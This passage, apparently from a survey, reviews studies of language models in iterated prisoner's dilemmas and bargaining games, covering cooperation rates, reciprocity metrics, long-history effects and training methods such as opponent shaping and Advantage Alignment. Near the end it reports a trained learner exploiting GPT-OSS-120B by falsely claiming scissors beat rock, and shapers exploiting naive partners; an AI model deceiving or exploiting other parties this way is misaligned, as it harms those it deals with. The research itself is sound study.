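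Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not apply backward induction. Another possible reason is that Affonso's prompt gave the rules, the history and a request for a choice, but didn't tell the models to maximise their own points, so the model may have been pursuing some other goal. Tewolde and colleagues did include that instruction.

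The cooperation rates are also not fully comparable. Nine of the most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial of each combination. The other 16, mostly cheaper models, also played each other. A tit-for-tat player cooperates ten times in ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator but only once with a constant defector, so its overall rate depends heavily on its partners. Claude's cooperation may have fallen between the first and last rounds partly because its partners defected. A model's cooperation rates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects are better evidence of how it plays.

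Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Upgrading an agent's model may therefore change its strategy considerably.

### Separating reciprocity from persistence

A model that usually cooperates after its partner does might not be reciprocating. For example, two copies of a player might each repeat their own last move regardless of what the other does. If both start with the same move, whether cooperation or defection, they make that move in every round. Each copy's move then always matches its partner's last one, so both look like tit-for-tat players.

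Han and colleagues separate these possibilities using the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy, where the first letter is again the player's own last move:

reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]

persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]

matching = ½[(p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC)].

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move, averaged over the player's own last move. Persistence is the effect of the player's own last move, averaged over the partner's. Matching measures whether the player cooperates more after the two made the same move. Some simple strategies have these values:

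| Strategy | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always-cooperate or always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models, though only slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5. Reciprocity was still positive in four models, so most did respond to their partners, but it was negative in Qwen.

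Pooling the games from both personas could exaggerate persistence, and so could grim trigger. If a model always cooperates under one persona and always defects under the other, its last move perfectly predicts its next one in the pooled data, even though it has no persistence under either persona. Qwen came close to this at the smallest payoffs, where its cooperation rate differed by 91 percentage points between the personas. Grim trigger produces some persistence because a player that has begun to punish continues whatever the partner does.

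Persistence can't explain all the behaviour Affonso observed. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round but rarely did so after its partner defected, so it must have changed its move in response. The two studies also tested different models, as Han and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### When a longer memory hurts

Tit-for-tat needs to remember only one round, but a language model may respond to everything in its prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how much history models could see in games of up to 500 rounds, where the chance of another round was 99%. They tested seven open models, each against copies of itself, in the same four games as Tewolde and colleagues. These are some of the cooperation rates:

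| Game | Model | 2 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Mistral-7B | 97% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The other five models | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 4% |
| Public goods | Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The size of the effect varied widely. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game, for example, fell only from 38% to 35%.

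These results are compatible with the flat response that Tewolde and colleagues found, because their study varied the length of the history only between two and four rounds, and only in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, even 80 rounds of history didn't affect most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested.

The likely cause is that old defections stay in the prompt. A language model's replies can vary between runs, so it may occasionally defect for no strategic reason. The partner retaliates, and both moves can then trigger further retaliation for many rounds. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced all except the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game largely recovered, so the content of the history mattered more than its length.

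Asking for written reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round when it gave only its move, but in 7% of rounds when it had to reason first. The models often used their reasoning to list past defections, which may have made retaliation seem more justified.

Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, it then cooperated almost all the time in all four games. The examples were selected for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of what other players do. Unconditional cooperators also do well against copies of themselves. A match against a constant defector would show whether the model still defects when exploited.

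### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

To respond well, a model has to work out what its partner is doing. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Chaipat, Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 does this. The model played 30-round games against five fixed strategies and could see the last ten rounds. The researchers stopped its reasoning after each sentence and measured which strategy it would attribute to its partner and which move it would choose.

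The model usually assessed its partner before choosing a move. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the rest, as a selfish player should once it knows its partner won't retaliate.

The model misidentified tit-for-tat more often, in almost half of the rounds. In 95% of these cases, it had reached the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misclassified its partner as a constant defector. It therefore kept defecting, and the partner's retaliation seemed to confirm the classification.

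Some of these errors were unavoidable because tit-for-tat and always-defect leave the same record after ten rounds of mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, a player could tell them apart by cooperating once, which would lose only 1 point against a constant defector and would restore cooperation with a tit-for-tat player. The model's growing confidence made it less likely to reconsider. Downing's program had a similar problem in Axelrod's first tournament, where its early defections led it to predict that some conditional cooperators would never cooperate.

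### Training language models against each other

Training can remove the cooperative habits a model starts with. Piche and colleagues trained several families of language models by self-play, rewarding each agent only for its own payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated some of the time at first but defected after training. They also became greedy in two bargaining games. In one of these, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. The agents learned to report their hands honestly and then demand all the coins.

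Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found that two copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, likewise learned to defect against each other and earned 1 point per round. They then replaced one copy with a shaper, an agent trained to maximise its total reward over several games while its partner learned between games. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and its partner 0.10. The partner had not even learned to protect itself by always defecting, which would have guaranteed it at least 1 point.

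The shaper led its partner into mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome. This shows that a language model can teach a learner to cooperate, but not that a selfish one would do so under the original payoffs. Meulemans and colleagues had found that extortionate agents became cooperative when trained against each other, whereas Garcia Segura and colleagues matched their shapers with naive learners.

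Piche and colleagues obtained reciprocity with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A₁, is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁ + βγHA₂

instead, where A₂ is the partner's advantage from the same action, H is the sum of the agent's earlier advantages with recent ones weighted more, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. H is positive if things have gone well for the agent and negative if they have gone badly.

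Suppose helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3, and βγ is 0.5. If H is 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If H is −2, the total is −4, so it becomes less likely to help. The agent therefore learns to reward a partner when things have gone well and to withdraw help when they haven't. Training requires access to the partner's advantages, but running the trained agent does not.

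In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a defector. The measures that Lerer and Peysakhovich used for amTFT can also summarise the results in Trust-and-Split. They are the agent's payoff with its own kind, its safety against a selfish partner and the partner's incentive to cooperate:

| Training | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
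|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 0 | −10.0 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | −10.0 | −0.7 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | −1.3 | 7.1 |

Only Advantage Alignment gave the partner a reason to cooperate, with little risk to the agent. But exploiting an unconditional cooperator gained only 0.7 points in this game, so the temptation to defect was weak. In the other bargaining game, where the temptation was larger, the trained agents again did better with each other than selfish agents did with each other, and they lost little to a selfish partner.

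Piche and colleagues also tested whether a selfish learner could exploit a fixed opponent in Trust-and-Split. The learner managed to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, set to use little reasoning, after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock, so it should get more of the coins. It learned to cooperate with an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's Learner had with an amTFT Teacher in Coins.

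The method failed in two of eight training runs with Qwen-2.5-7B, which ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings with Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the agents began to produce malformed replies.
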